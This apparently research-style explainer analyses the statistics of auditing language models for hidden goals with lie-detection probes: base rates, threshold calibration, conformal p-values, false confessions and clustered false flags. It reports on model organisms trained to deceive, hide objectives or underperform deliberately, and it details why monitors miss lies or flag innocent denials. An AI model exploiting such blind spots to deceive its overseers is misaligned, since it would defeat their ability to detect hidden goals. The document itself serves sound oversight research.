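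There are better probes than the one in the example, at least for some models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. Their probe separated the model's false denials from its honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7%. At a threshold with a 2% false positive rate, it caught 94% of the lies. If those rates held for the list of 5,000, the scan would produce 4.7 correct flags and 100 false ones, for a precision of 4.5%. That precision is lower than in the example, even though the probe catches more lies, because the false positive rate is twice as high.

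Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe did worse, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on models trained to lie. If its false positive rate there was 1%, that accuracy would mean a true positive rate of 31%. The scan would then flag only 1.6 of the 5 hidden propositions on average, and its precision would be 3%.

A longer list raises both the chance of finding a hidden fact and the number of false flags. With the example's detector and the invented coverage figures from earlier (45% for a list of 100, plus 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase), a scan of 100 candidates finds a single hidden fact 33% of the time and produces about 1 false flag. A scan of 1,000 finds it 44% of the time with 10 false flags, and a scan of 10,000 finds it 55% of the time with 100. The last 9,000 candidates therefore add 11 percentage points to the chance of success and 90 false flags to check.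 Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check a flag and how bad it would be to miss the hidden fact.

### Why the highest score may be innocent

A long list will have a very high score somewhere even if every proposition on it is innocent. An auditor with 54 flags can sensibly start with the highest-scoring proposition, but that proposition may still be innocent.

Suppose the scores of innocent propositions are independent and follow a normal distribution. If F(y) is the probability that one innocent proposition scores below y, then the probability that all n propositions score below y is F(y)^n. The median highest score is the y at which this equals one half. For 5,000 propositions, F(y) must be 0.99986, which puts y about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. A single innocent proposition chosen in advance has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of scoring that high, so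 the result would look impressive to someone who didn't know how many propositions the auditor had scanned.

How often a hidden proposition would rank first depends on how its score compares with those of innocent propositions. If the two groups' scores have the same spread but hidden propositions have a higher mean, the example's error rates imply that the means are 2.9 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of 0.98. The figures below assume that the list contains exactly one hidden proposition.

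| Length of list | Median highest innocent score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that the hidden proposition scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 24% |
| 50,000 | 4.2 | 11% |

If a list of 5,000 candidates includes one hidden proposition, a typical flag is correct 1.4% of the time. The top-ranked proposition is much more likely to be correct, but it is still innocent about three times in four. If the hidden proposition isn't on the list, the top-ranked one is always innocent.

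The auditor could instead raise the threshold. On the same assumptions, a threshold high enough to make half of the flags correct would reduce the true positive rate from 73% to about 14%. Real scores may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, in which case more innocent propositions would score high.

The highest score is also likely to exaggerate how strong the evidence is. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) studied this by looking for patterns in a language model's errors on half of a set of 160 questions, then checking them on the other half. The largest pattern was a higher error rate on questions that needed a longer chain of lookups, with a difference of 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. Of the six patterns that passed both checks, the three largest shrank in the second half and the three smallest grew. This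 is what one would expect when luck helps decide which result ranks highest, although the patterns overlapped a good deal and so are not six separate confirmations.

Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors in another dataset so that any pattern they found would be false. Their search flagged at least one of 41 candidates in 23% of trials, even with a rule meant to limit false findings. Requiring the pattern to reappear in fresh data reduced the rate to 8.5%.

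### Screening employees for spies

Governments have had the same problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies. Its calculations assume an AUROC of 0.90, higher than the Council expected in real use.

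| Threshold | Spies flagged | Innocent employees flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

At the stricter threshold, the test correctly classifies more than 99.5% of the employees but misses 8 of the 10 spies. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees at federal agencies.

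In the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph test of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct one far more than either the threshold or the accuracy of the test. This is because, by the precision formula, that number is proportional to (1 − π)/π for fixed error rates, where π is the base rate. The ratio is 1 when half of the people are guilty and 999 when one in 1,000 is. The Council warned readers not to take its exact figures literally, because they depend on a simplified model of the test, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

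A brainstormed proposition is much like an employee in a mass screening, since nothing in particular points to it. A proposition that the auditor tests because of a suspicious training document is more like a criminal suspect, so the same score on the same probe would be more likely to indicate a real secret.

A false positive does less harm in a model audit than in workplace polygraph screening, where it can end an innocent person's career. A false flag on a proposition mostly wastes the auditor's time, as long as nobody acts on it without checking. The Council advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a positive result only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often screen patients with an imperfect test because they have a more accurate one for those who test positive, but the Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

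Auditors might be able to use some existing tests as a follow-up to the scan. For example, Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test could be impractical to run on 5,000 candidates but practical for the 54 that the scan flags. Those 54 would include, on average, 3.7 of the 5 things the model is hiding.

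## Where does the threshold come from, and does it hold on new propositions?

The calculations so far have mostly used an assumed false positive rate of 1%. To get that rate, the auditor has to choose a threshold using a calibration set of examples known to be innocent.

### Setting the threshold

The auditor runs the probe on every example in the calibration set, ranks the scores and picks a value that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 examples, any value between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores works. If innocent propositions in the audit get scores like those in the calibration set, about 1% of them will exceed the threshold too.

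This procedure needs no examples of lies, which is convenient because confirmed lies are scarce. But it does nothing to ensure that the scan catches lies.

The error rates in the earlier example of 5,000 candidates come from a probe calibrated in this way, described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Each training example combines an instruction to be honest or deceptive with the beginning of a true statement. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bajwa and Poesio rebuild the probe for a smaller model and give the example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The statement's last five words are missing, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only the statement, which has the same words under both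 instructions.

The Apollo probe scores each token in a reply and averages the scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calibrated its threshold on replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, aiming for 1% of those replies to exceed it.

### An error in the released code

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the probe's published 96% true positive rate on role-played lies only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the token scores from all the calibration replies and chose a threshold that 1% of them exceeded. It should have averaged the scores within each reply first, then chosen a threshold that 1% of the averages exceeded. With that correction, the true positive rate fell to 73.2%.

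The two procedures can differ, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose an auditor has ten innocent replies and wants a threshold that one in ten exceeds.

| Replies | Tokens in each | Token scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 long replies | 100 | half 0, half 2 | 1 |
| 1 short reply | 5 | all 4 | 4 |
| 1 short reply | 5 | all 5 | 5 |

The top tenth of the 810 tokens is 81 tokens. Ten of these come from the short replies and the other 71 score 2, so the threshold is 2. If the auditor averages within replies first, the threshold is 4, because only one reply has a higher average.

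With a threshold of 2, the probe flags two of the ten innocent replies, twice the target. It also catches a lie with an average score of 3, which it would miss with a threshold of 4. The mistake therefore makes the probe seem better at catching lies and hides the extra false positives.

The short replies cause the problem because they make up 2 of the 10 replies but only 10 of the 810 tokens. Without them, the probe would make the opposite error and flag nothing, because the token threshold would still be 2 but every reply would average 1.

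The same probe caught more lies with the real token threshold, so that threshold must have been too low, though Cooney and colleagues don't explain why. If scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, a threshold that catches 96% of the lies would flag about 12% of the calibration replies. On the list of 5,000 candidates, that rate would produce about 580 false flags instead of 50.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that the choice of threshold was unstable. Small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies the probe caught.

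### Everyday replies and questions about goals

Even a correctly calculated threshold may not suit an audit. Alpaca replies mostly help with ordinary tasks, whereas an auditor asks the model about itself, often about possible wrongdoing. The innocent answers are also denials. If any of these differences raises the probe's scores, the scan will flag more than 1% of innocent propositions.

The next table shows how much this could matter for the list of 5,000 candidates, 5 of them hidden. It uses the same normal distributions and threshold as before, but shifts every score in the audit up or down by the same amount.

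| Shift in audit scores (standard deviations) | False positive rate | True positive rate | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | under 0.001% | 8% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 35% | 2 |
| 0 | 1% | 73% | 50 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 87% | 169 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 461 |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row, because the shift leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Thresholds for other detectors have been off by similar amounts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a simple probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. The probe then flagged 12–26% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model and the source of the prompts.

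*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger change for a detector that compares texts instead of reading activations. At its calibrated threshold, the detector flagged none of 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On legitimate tasks with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Calibration had also reduced the number of real problems the detector caught in the first model from 11 of 19 to 1. Because the templates and formats changed together, their effects can't be separated.

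### When the direction changes too

A new threshold would fix a shift in the probe's scores. In an unfamiliar setting, the probe may also stop ranking lies above honest answers, which is harder to fix.

A longer conversation can be enough to make a truth probe unreliable. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on single statements and tested them on conversations with two 8-billion-parameter models. The probes worked well on short conversations that ended with the true or false claim, but poorly when unrelated small talk followed it. Adding a fixed closing instruction to look for lies in the conversation helped a lot. Even an instruction to count letters helped somewhat, so part of the problem seems to be that the conversations ended in different ways.

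Ichmoukhamedov and Martens made these tests easier for the probes by centring the activations separately for each format and topic, which removes the kind of shift shown in the table. As they point out, nobody can do this with a single new conversation, so a detector used in practice would need another way to find the right centre or a separate threshold for each format.

Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction, sometimes in a way that helps the probe generalize. An auditor should therefore use the same instructions for calibration and for the audit.

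Changes in style were more damaging in Kumar (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, where they caused probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean text to fail. Training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles that were not in the training data. But more variety doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied instructions to deceive, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

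How well a probe works on new propositions may also depend on their subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different question-answering tasks. Probes trained on general factual recall worked on one another's tasks, but most pairs of probes pointed in very different directions, and a probe worked on another task only when the two probes' directions were similar.

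Bajwa and Poesio's results also suggest that a probe does best on material similar to its training data. Their best probes for deception had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the kind used in training. The best score was 0.992 on a set of lies where, as in training, only the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) separated honest from deceptive replies. It was 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where the replies themselves differed. The original Apollo probe scored 0.964 on those scenarios with a much larger model, so model size may explain some of the drop.

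Some probes do worse than chance on some datasets. After entering a lie-detection competition in July 2026, the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on 28 datasets, which ranged from factual lies to secret keeping and deliberate underperformance. Every probe did very well on some datasets but was inverted on at least one, meaning it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. EleutherAI thinks the probes detect real signals that accompany lying in some settings but mean something else in others.

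No threshold can make an inverted probe useful, because its flags would be less likely to be correct than propositions picked at random from the list. Reversing the scores would help only if the auditor knew which subjects caused the inversion, and finding that out requires confirmed lies on those subjects.

Cooney and colleagues provide the evidence closest to an audit. They told a model in its system prompt to use the user's gender but deny knowing it. The Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.68 on these denials and 0.91 on a broad set of prompted lies about trivia. Its balanced accuracy on the denials was 0.50, which is chance level. They had not trained the model to lie, so the probe's poor performance probably had more to do with this kind of secret than with training.

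### Good rankings with bad thresholds

EleutherAI's report includes cases where a probe ranked examples well but its threshold classified them poorly. On one dataset with a Qwen model, one of the competition's baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, and the best possible threshold about 0.88.

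Another baseline, of the "did you lie?" type, had an AUROC of 0.854 on the same data but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, so at its threshold it flagged lies and honest answers at the same rate.

The Apollo probe shows a similar gap on models trained to lie, with a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. At that balanced accuracy, the true positive rate is only 4 percentage points above the false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using Alpaca replies, which may explain some of the gap, but most of it could come from combining a weak detector with a strict threshold. Under the same normal assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only about 8% of lies at an actual false positive rate of 1%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

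A looser threshold could raise the balanced accuracy to about 0.68, but the probe would then flag 32% of innocent propositions. On the list of 5,000, that is nearly 1,600 false flags. Recalibration would help a detector that ranks propositions well in the audit, but it wouldn't make this probe useful for a long list.

### Finding a closer calibration set

An auditor can reduce the mismatch by calibrating on innocent propositions that resemble the candidates. Cooney and colleagues did this in part with their "did you lie?" probe. They calibrated it on Alpaca replies, adding the same follow-up question that they would ask in the audit, so the calibration data matched the audit in format but not in subject.

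To match the subject too, the auditor would need questions about goals that the model definitely doesn't have. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. This affects calibration as well as evaluation, because the auditor would already have to know that the model's denials are honest, which is much of what an audit tries to establish.

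A hidden proposition mistakenly included in the calibration set tends to raise the threshold. With 100 calibration examples and a 1% target, only one example may score above the threshold. If that one is a hidden proposition, the threshold must be at least as high as the highest score among the other 99. With 1,000 examples, ten may score above the threshold, and a single hidden proposition would take only one of those ten places.

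Some propositions are very unlikely to be secrets. For example, a model can hardly be hiding a preference for a company whose name the auditor has just invented. But propositions about invented companies could still get different scores from propositions about real ones, so the auditor would need to check for this.

The auditor can also take calibration scores from the list itself. If nearly all of the 5,000 candidates are innocent, the auditor can set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. The calibration propositions then match the list's format and mix of subjects, but this method always produces 50 flags, even when the model is hiding nothing. It also doesn't help if propositions on one sensitive subject score much higher than the rest of the list.

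*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, subtracting each probe's median score on Alpaca from its other scores. This puts different probes on a common scale, but it doesn't remove any difference between Alpaca replies and audit answers. On one set of lies about known facts, choosing probes to match the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374, worse than chance, to 0.697.

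### Turning scores into p-values

A probe's raw score means little by itself, since one probe might score innocent answers around 0 and another around 40. A p-value puts scores on a common scale by giving the probability that an innocent proposition would score at least as high as the candidate. A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of innocent propositions would score at least that high. The chance that the candidate is innocent can differ from 1%, because it also depends on the base rate and on how hidden propositions score.

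An auditor rarely knows the exact distribution of innocent scores, so the p-value has to come from the calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the calibration set has n examples and high scores are suspicious, then

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (n + 1).

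Suppose the auditor has 999 calibration scores and 4 of them are at least as high as the candidate's. The p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. For a 1% false positive rate, the auditor flags candidates with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

The formula uses the candidate's rank among the calibration examples. Adding the candidate's score to the n calibration scores makes n + 1 in total. If the candidate is innocent and resembles the calibration examples, it is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top k is k/(n + 1). The candidate with 4 scores above it ranks fifth out of 1,000.

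With n calibration examples, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), because no candidate can rank higher than first. The minimum is 0.01 with 99 examples and 0.001 with 999. A score barely above the highest calibration score gets the same p-value as one far above it. One of the test sets that Bajwa and Poesio used has only 27 honest examples. If an auditor calibrated on them, no p-value could be lower than about 0.036, so a 1% threshold would flag nothing.

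The method assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the innocent candidate and the calibration examples is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that guarantees of this kind hold for any scoring method, even with small calibration sets. The false positive guarantee would therefore hold even for a probe that produced random numbers, although such a probe would flag hidden propositions no more often than innocent ones.

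Alpaca replies and denials of hidden goals are probably not exchangeable. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to language models used as classifiers, states that its false positive guarantee requires exchangeability and doesn't extend to arbitrary changes in the data.

### One auditor, one calibration set

Even when the examples are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets an auditor might have drawn. Some sets contain too few high-scoring examples, which makes the threshold too low, and others contain too many. An auditor uses one set for every proposition, so a threshold that is too low raises the false positive rate for the whole scan.

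Bates and colleagues use an existing result that gives the exact distribution of the actual false positive rate across calibration sets when scores are continuous. For a target rate a, it is a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is (n + 1) × a rounded down. The next table gives the range that covers the middle 90% of calibration sets for a 1% target.

| Calibration examples | Actual false positive rate | Expected false flags from 5,000 innocent propositions |
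|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.05–3.0% | 3–149 |
| 999 | 0.5–1.6% | 27–78 |
| 9,999 | 0.8–1.2% | 42–58 |

With 99 examples, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single example determines it. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 examples, the actual false positive rate could exceed 1.5%. By the same formula, this would happen to about 3% of auditors.

An auditor can also use a stricter p-value, which raises the ordinary one enough that the guarantee holds for, say, at least 90% of auditors and not just on average. With 1,000 calibration examples, one version of this adjustment raises the lowest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The auditor gets a more dependable false positive rate but will miss some hidden propositions that the ordinary p-value would have flagged.

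The stricter p-value still requires calibration examples that resemble the innocent propositions in the audit. If they don't, collecting more of them only gives the auditor a more precise estimate of a false positive rate that doesn't apply to the audit.

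## Why do some innocent propositions get flagged again and again?

A false positive rate is an average, and some innocent propositions may be much more likely to cause a flag than others. Suppose a scan of 5,000 innocent propositions produces 50 false flags on average. Each proposition might have a 1% chance of a flag, or 100 propositions about one sensitive subject might have a 50% chance each and the rest almost none. To tell which is true, the auditor can reword the whole list and scan it again. The two scans will share 0.5 false flags on average if the errors are spread evenly, and 25 if they are concentrated on one subject.

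An error is random if it depends on accidents of wording or context, and is unlikely to recur when the question changes. It is systematic if it comes from something similar propositions share, such as their subject or the form of the question. Scanning the same list twice won't show which kind an error is, because a probe always gives the same activations the same score.

The score of an innocent claim in its jth wording can be split into two parts,

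score_j = b + e_j,

where b is the same for every wording of the claim and e_j varies from one wording to the next. If the auditor averages the scores of n wordings, and the e_j are independent, the variance of that average across innocent claims is

Var(b) + Var(e)/n.

Adding more wordings shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first.

### Confessions to traits the model doesn't have

The clearest evidence of repeated errors comes from models' answers rather than probe scores. In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues report asking ordinary models yes-or-no questions about hidden traits that nobody had trained into them, so any "yes" was a false confession.

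| Questions | False confessions by Llama 3.3 70B | False confessions by other ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 about objectives and training | 4 | not tested |
| 11 about deliberate underperformance | 3 | Llama 3.1 8B: 6; Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models: 0 |
| 160 about four AuditBench traits, 40 on each | 31 (17.5–20% for each trait) | Qwen 3.5 27B: 1; Qwen 3.6 27B: 4 (0–2.5% for each trait) |

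The figure of 4 in 22 probably understates the problem. The appendix's text describes five false confessions, but its table contains four. Six of the table's 21 questions are about ordinary aims, such as being helpful, which the model rightly affirmed. It falsely affirmed 4 of the other 15, or 27%.

Small changes in wording could reverse the answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". It said it aimed to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, but denied having an "explicit objective" to do what they rate highly.

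Many models gave the same wrong answer to other questions. One question was whether the model was trained to underperform only on capture-the-flag tasks (hacking exercises) and only when it has tools. The answer was yes for both Llama models and all five model organisms in the test, but this was true of only one of the seven.

Even a correct confession may be no evidence that a model has the trait. Cooney and colleagues also put the 22 questions to a Llama 3.3 70B replica of the model from the auditing game. It correctly confessed on three, but ordinary Llama had also said yes to two of those. An auditor would notice this only by questioning a model without the trait, a comparison that a later section discusses.

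Cooney and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.3 70B is unreliable at introspection. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the much smaller gpt-oss 20B made no false confessions. The weakness may be less common in newer models, but it still affects the evidence on lie detectors because many model organisms in that research, including AuditBench's main set, are built on Llama 3.3 70B.

### How false confessions mislead a probe

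A truth probe could score a proposition correctly even when the model's answer about it is wrong. Problems arise when researchers use such answers to train or evaluate a probe.

Cooney and colleagues have good reason to discard false confessions when they train the "did you lie?" probe. If a model tells the truth and then says that it lied, the conversation is labeled "honest", but the probe reads a false reply. Enough of these examples would teach the probe to treat the activations behind a false reply as a sign of honesty.

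False confessions can also make a good probe look bad. Suppose Llama says it has a hidden objective but denies having a secret one. A researcher who takes the first answer as proof of what Llama believes will count the denial as a lie. The test then records a missed lie for a probe that correctly scores the denial as honest, and credits a probe that flags it. The researcher might then choose the worse probe, or lower the threshold to catch more of these supposed lies, and later audits would flag more innocent denials.

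Wrong labels can enter a test in other ways. Cooney and colleagues checked a published test set in which Llama 3.3 70B seems to answer questions wrongly to avoid helping with something harmful. Another model disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but where it is right, some of the "lies" may be correct answers.

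An auditor who treated every "yes" as a flag would get 31 false flags from the 160 AuditBench questions. Running a lie detector on those replies wouldn't confirm the traits, because flagging a "yes" as a lie would suggest that the model does not have the trait.

### Disagreement without a lie

A probe can disagree with a model's answer even when the model isn't hiding anything. By 2023, several studies had found that probes were slightly more accurate than models' own answers on factual questions, and some researchers described the difference as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. It used three sets of factual questions and two models that are very weak by current standards, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

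They sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model's answers into three types. In "confabulation", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong, though they did not mean that the model intended to deceive. Cases of "deception" were common in only one of the three datasets, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the answer was uncertain.

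When the probe and GPT-J's answers disagreed, the probe wasn't always right. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5% of the time, so the answers must have contained some information that the probe lacked.

Liu and colleagues could separate "deception" from probe errors because they knew the correct answers. An auditor doesn't, and so can't tell a confident probe error from a lie the probe has detected. The auditor can at least record the probability the model gave its answer. A flag on a "no" is more likely to reflect uncertainty if the model gave that answer a probability of 55% than if it gave it 99%.

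Unfamiliar wording is one source of uncertainty. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. Probes did worse the less a statement resembled ordinary text, as measured by the probability the model assigned to it. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline wasn't just a failure of old probes to transfer. It also occurred on questions that the model had answered correctly.

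True and false statements about history became harder to separate than those about marketing or sociology, and the amount of training text on each subject didn't explain the difference. True and false propositions on a candidate list are probably also harder to separate on some subjects than on others. Where the model represents truth less distinctly, other properties of the sentence have more influence on the score, and every proposition on that subject may share those properties.

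### Surface features

A probe can learn a surface feature instead of truth. The earlier probe, for example, preferred wrong answers in the requested square brackets to correct answers in round ones. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested two other properties that tend to accompany truth. To separate truth from likelihood, they gave the model a series of questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made it more likely to continue with a wrong answer than a right one. To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they told the model to play someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.

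Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On Llama 3.3 70B, the "did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in the likelihood test and 0.993 in the belief test, but only 0.141 when the correct answer violated the formatting instruction. A probe that passes all three tests can still fail in other settings. On Gemma 4 31B, the same probe was almost perfect on all three, but its AUROC was 0.171 when von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt.

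An honest denial could cause a false positive in an audit. Suppose the auditor asks for only "yes" or "no", but the model answers questions about weapons with a cautious sentence. A probe that responds when the model disobeys instructions might then flag every question about weapons. Rewording the questions wouldn't help if the model kept answering this way.

Ordinary validation can miss such a fault. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on examples where a model follows its instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. Testing the probe on more examples of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem, because the two still coincide, so the researcher needs examples in which they differ. The paper also finds that a truth probe can fail even when another linear classifier could recover the truth from the activations.

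Individual words can also affect a proposition's score. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models to accept false facts, then trained a probe to separate those facts from true statements. It broke the probe down into interpretable features, some of which responded to words that suggest something normal or conservative rather than surprising. Many candidate propositions describe surprising behaviour, such as sabotage or secret loyalty. If an auditor's probe uses similar features, its scores for these propositions could be too high or too low as a group.

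### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-way probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested this with statements that use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", so no model could have learned whether they were true.

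Researchers let a mean-difference probe, similar to the one in the worked example at the start, abstain by labelling a statement "neither" if its score fell outside the ranges typical of true and false statements. In a test on word definitions with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe correctly labelled only 7% of the "neither" statements. It gave the rest scores typical of true or false statements.

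Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a three-class probe to deal with this, in the following steps.

1. They train three linear classifiers, which separate true statements from everything else, false statements from everything else, and "neither" statements from everything else.
2. Each classifier looks at all the tokens in a statement and learns which ones carry the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" completes the claim.
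3. A further step converts the three scores into probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" that add up to 1.
4. A calibration set determines when the probe should abstain because the result is ambiguous or unusual.

In the same test, this probe recognised almost all of the "neither" statements. It also outperformed the mean-difference probe across the 16 models and three subjects tested.

An auditor's list could contain many propositions of this third kind. A model may have no definite representation of whether it "values its own survival", but a two-way probe would still return a score. If the score is high and the model's answer is no, the scan flags the proposition, and it may also flag every related proposition about survival.

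The three-class probe might not solve this problem. Its "neither" examples all contain invented names, and the classifier for them often worked well in early layers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that these layers may respond to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens. "This model values its own survival" uses only familiar words. To test whether the probe would classify it as "neither", researchers would need examples that have no definite answer and no invented names. The mean-difference result also points to a risk for auditors who calibrate on invented companies, since innocent propositions about those companies may get misleadingly confident scores.

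### Role-play

If playing a character changes what a model represents as true, a scan could flag a proposition that is true only for the character. The earlier experiments with historical figures suggest that this effect is usually small, since training a model to speak as those figures barely raised the scores of false claims the figures would have believed.

Smaller effects may still matter for propositions that score near the threshold. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure lowered the scores of false claims, but by less when the figure would have believed the claim, and this held for all 15 personas. In the auditing game, one researcher used a prompt that described the assistant as having "potentially concerning behaviors". If an auditor ran a scan under that prompt, propositions that suit such a character might score higher than other innocent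 ones. The size of any such effect is unknown, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims about the world, not about the model itself.

Other kinds of training change more than the way a model speaks. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. After such training, Llama 3.3 70B's scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible moved more than a quarter of the way from the average false score to the average true one. The training also changed the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the directions before and after (1 would mean no change). High scores for many unpleasant propositions may therefore reflect a real change in the model, even if the model has none of the specific goals on the list.

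### Do probes track belief at all?

In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained truth probes on plain statements and found that most of the probes did worse than chance on negated ones. Adding some negated statements to the training data helped less than they expected.

Levinstein and Herrmann's main argument would apply even to a probe that handled negation well. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know, so they cannot rule out that a probe has learned "commonly believed" instead of "true", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledged about their own probe. A probe output of 90% also doesn't mean that the model is 90% confident, because training adjusts the probe to give accurate probabilities and doesn't change the model. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they consider largely an empirical question.

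Later researchers have disagreed about what the failures show. Haller and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the model, whose representation of truth seems to depend on familiar wording. Ying and colleagues argue that general and specialised truth directions coexist. If so, a probe that fails on a new kind of statement may have found a specialised one. Von Klinski and colleagues think their results support some of Levinstein and Herrmann's concerns, but they also made progress on them. The probe they trained partly on instructions to answer wrongly also had an AUROC of 0.976 on true and false answers under the same role-play prompt.

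Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report evidence that models use what probes detect. They shifted activations along the direction from their "true" classifier and measured the probability of the correct answer. Excluding models in which the method failed altogether, shifts in opposite directions had opposite and consistent effects for about 80% of statements on average.

These replies make it more plausible that probes can find something close to belief about ordinary facts. But a scan for hidden goals assumes that a model represents facts about its own goals in the same way, and none of the replies tests this.

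### Forty paraphrases of one innocent claim

A long list is likely to contain many versions of the same idea, especially if a language model wrote the list. Suppose 40 candidates are paraphrases of "this model favours one country's interests", and the model has no such preference. At a false positive rate of 1%, these 40 will produce 0.4 false flags on average. But if the probe makes the same error on all the paraphrases, it will tend to flag many of them or none.

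No published study appears to have measured this clustering, so the figures below are calculations. They use normally distributed scores, as before, and vary how much of the variance comes from b, the part of the score that every wording shares.

| Share of variance common to all wordings | Chance of any false flags | Average number when there are any | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 1.2 | less than 1 in 100 billion |
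| 50% | 15% | 2.6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 7% | 5.7 | 1.3% |

An auditor who saw 10 flags on different wordings of the same claim would rule out chance if they assumed that the errors were independent. But if the wordings share 80% of the variance, about one innocent claim in 80 will get 10 flags.

Suppose the 5,000 candidates are 125 innocent claims in 40 wordings each. The scan will still produce 50 false flags on average. If the errors are independent, the flags would fall on about 41 claims. If wordings of the same claim share 80% of their error variance, the flags would fall on about 9 claims, and one or two of these would have at least 10 flags each, which would make them look like the audit's best-supported findings.

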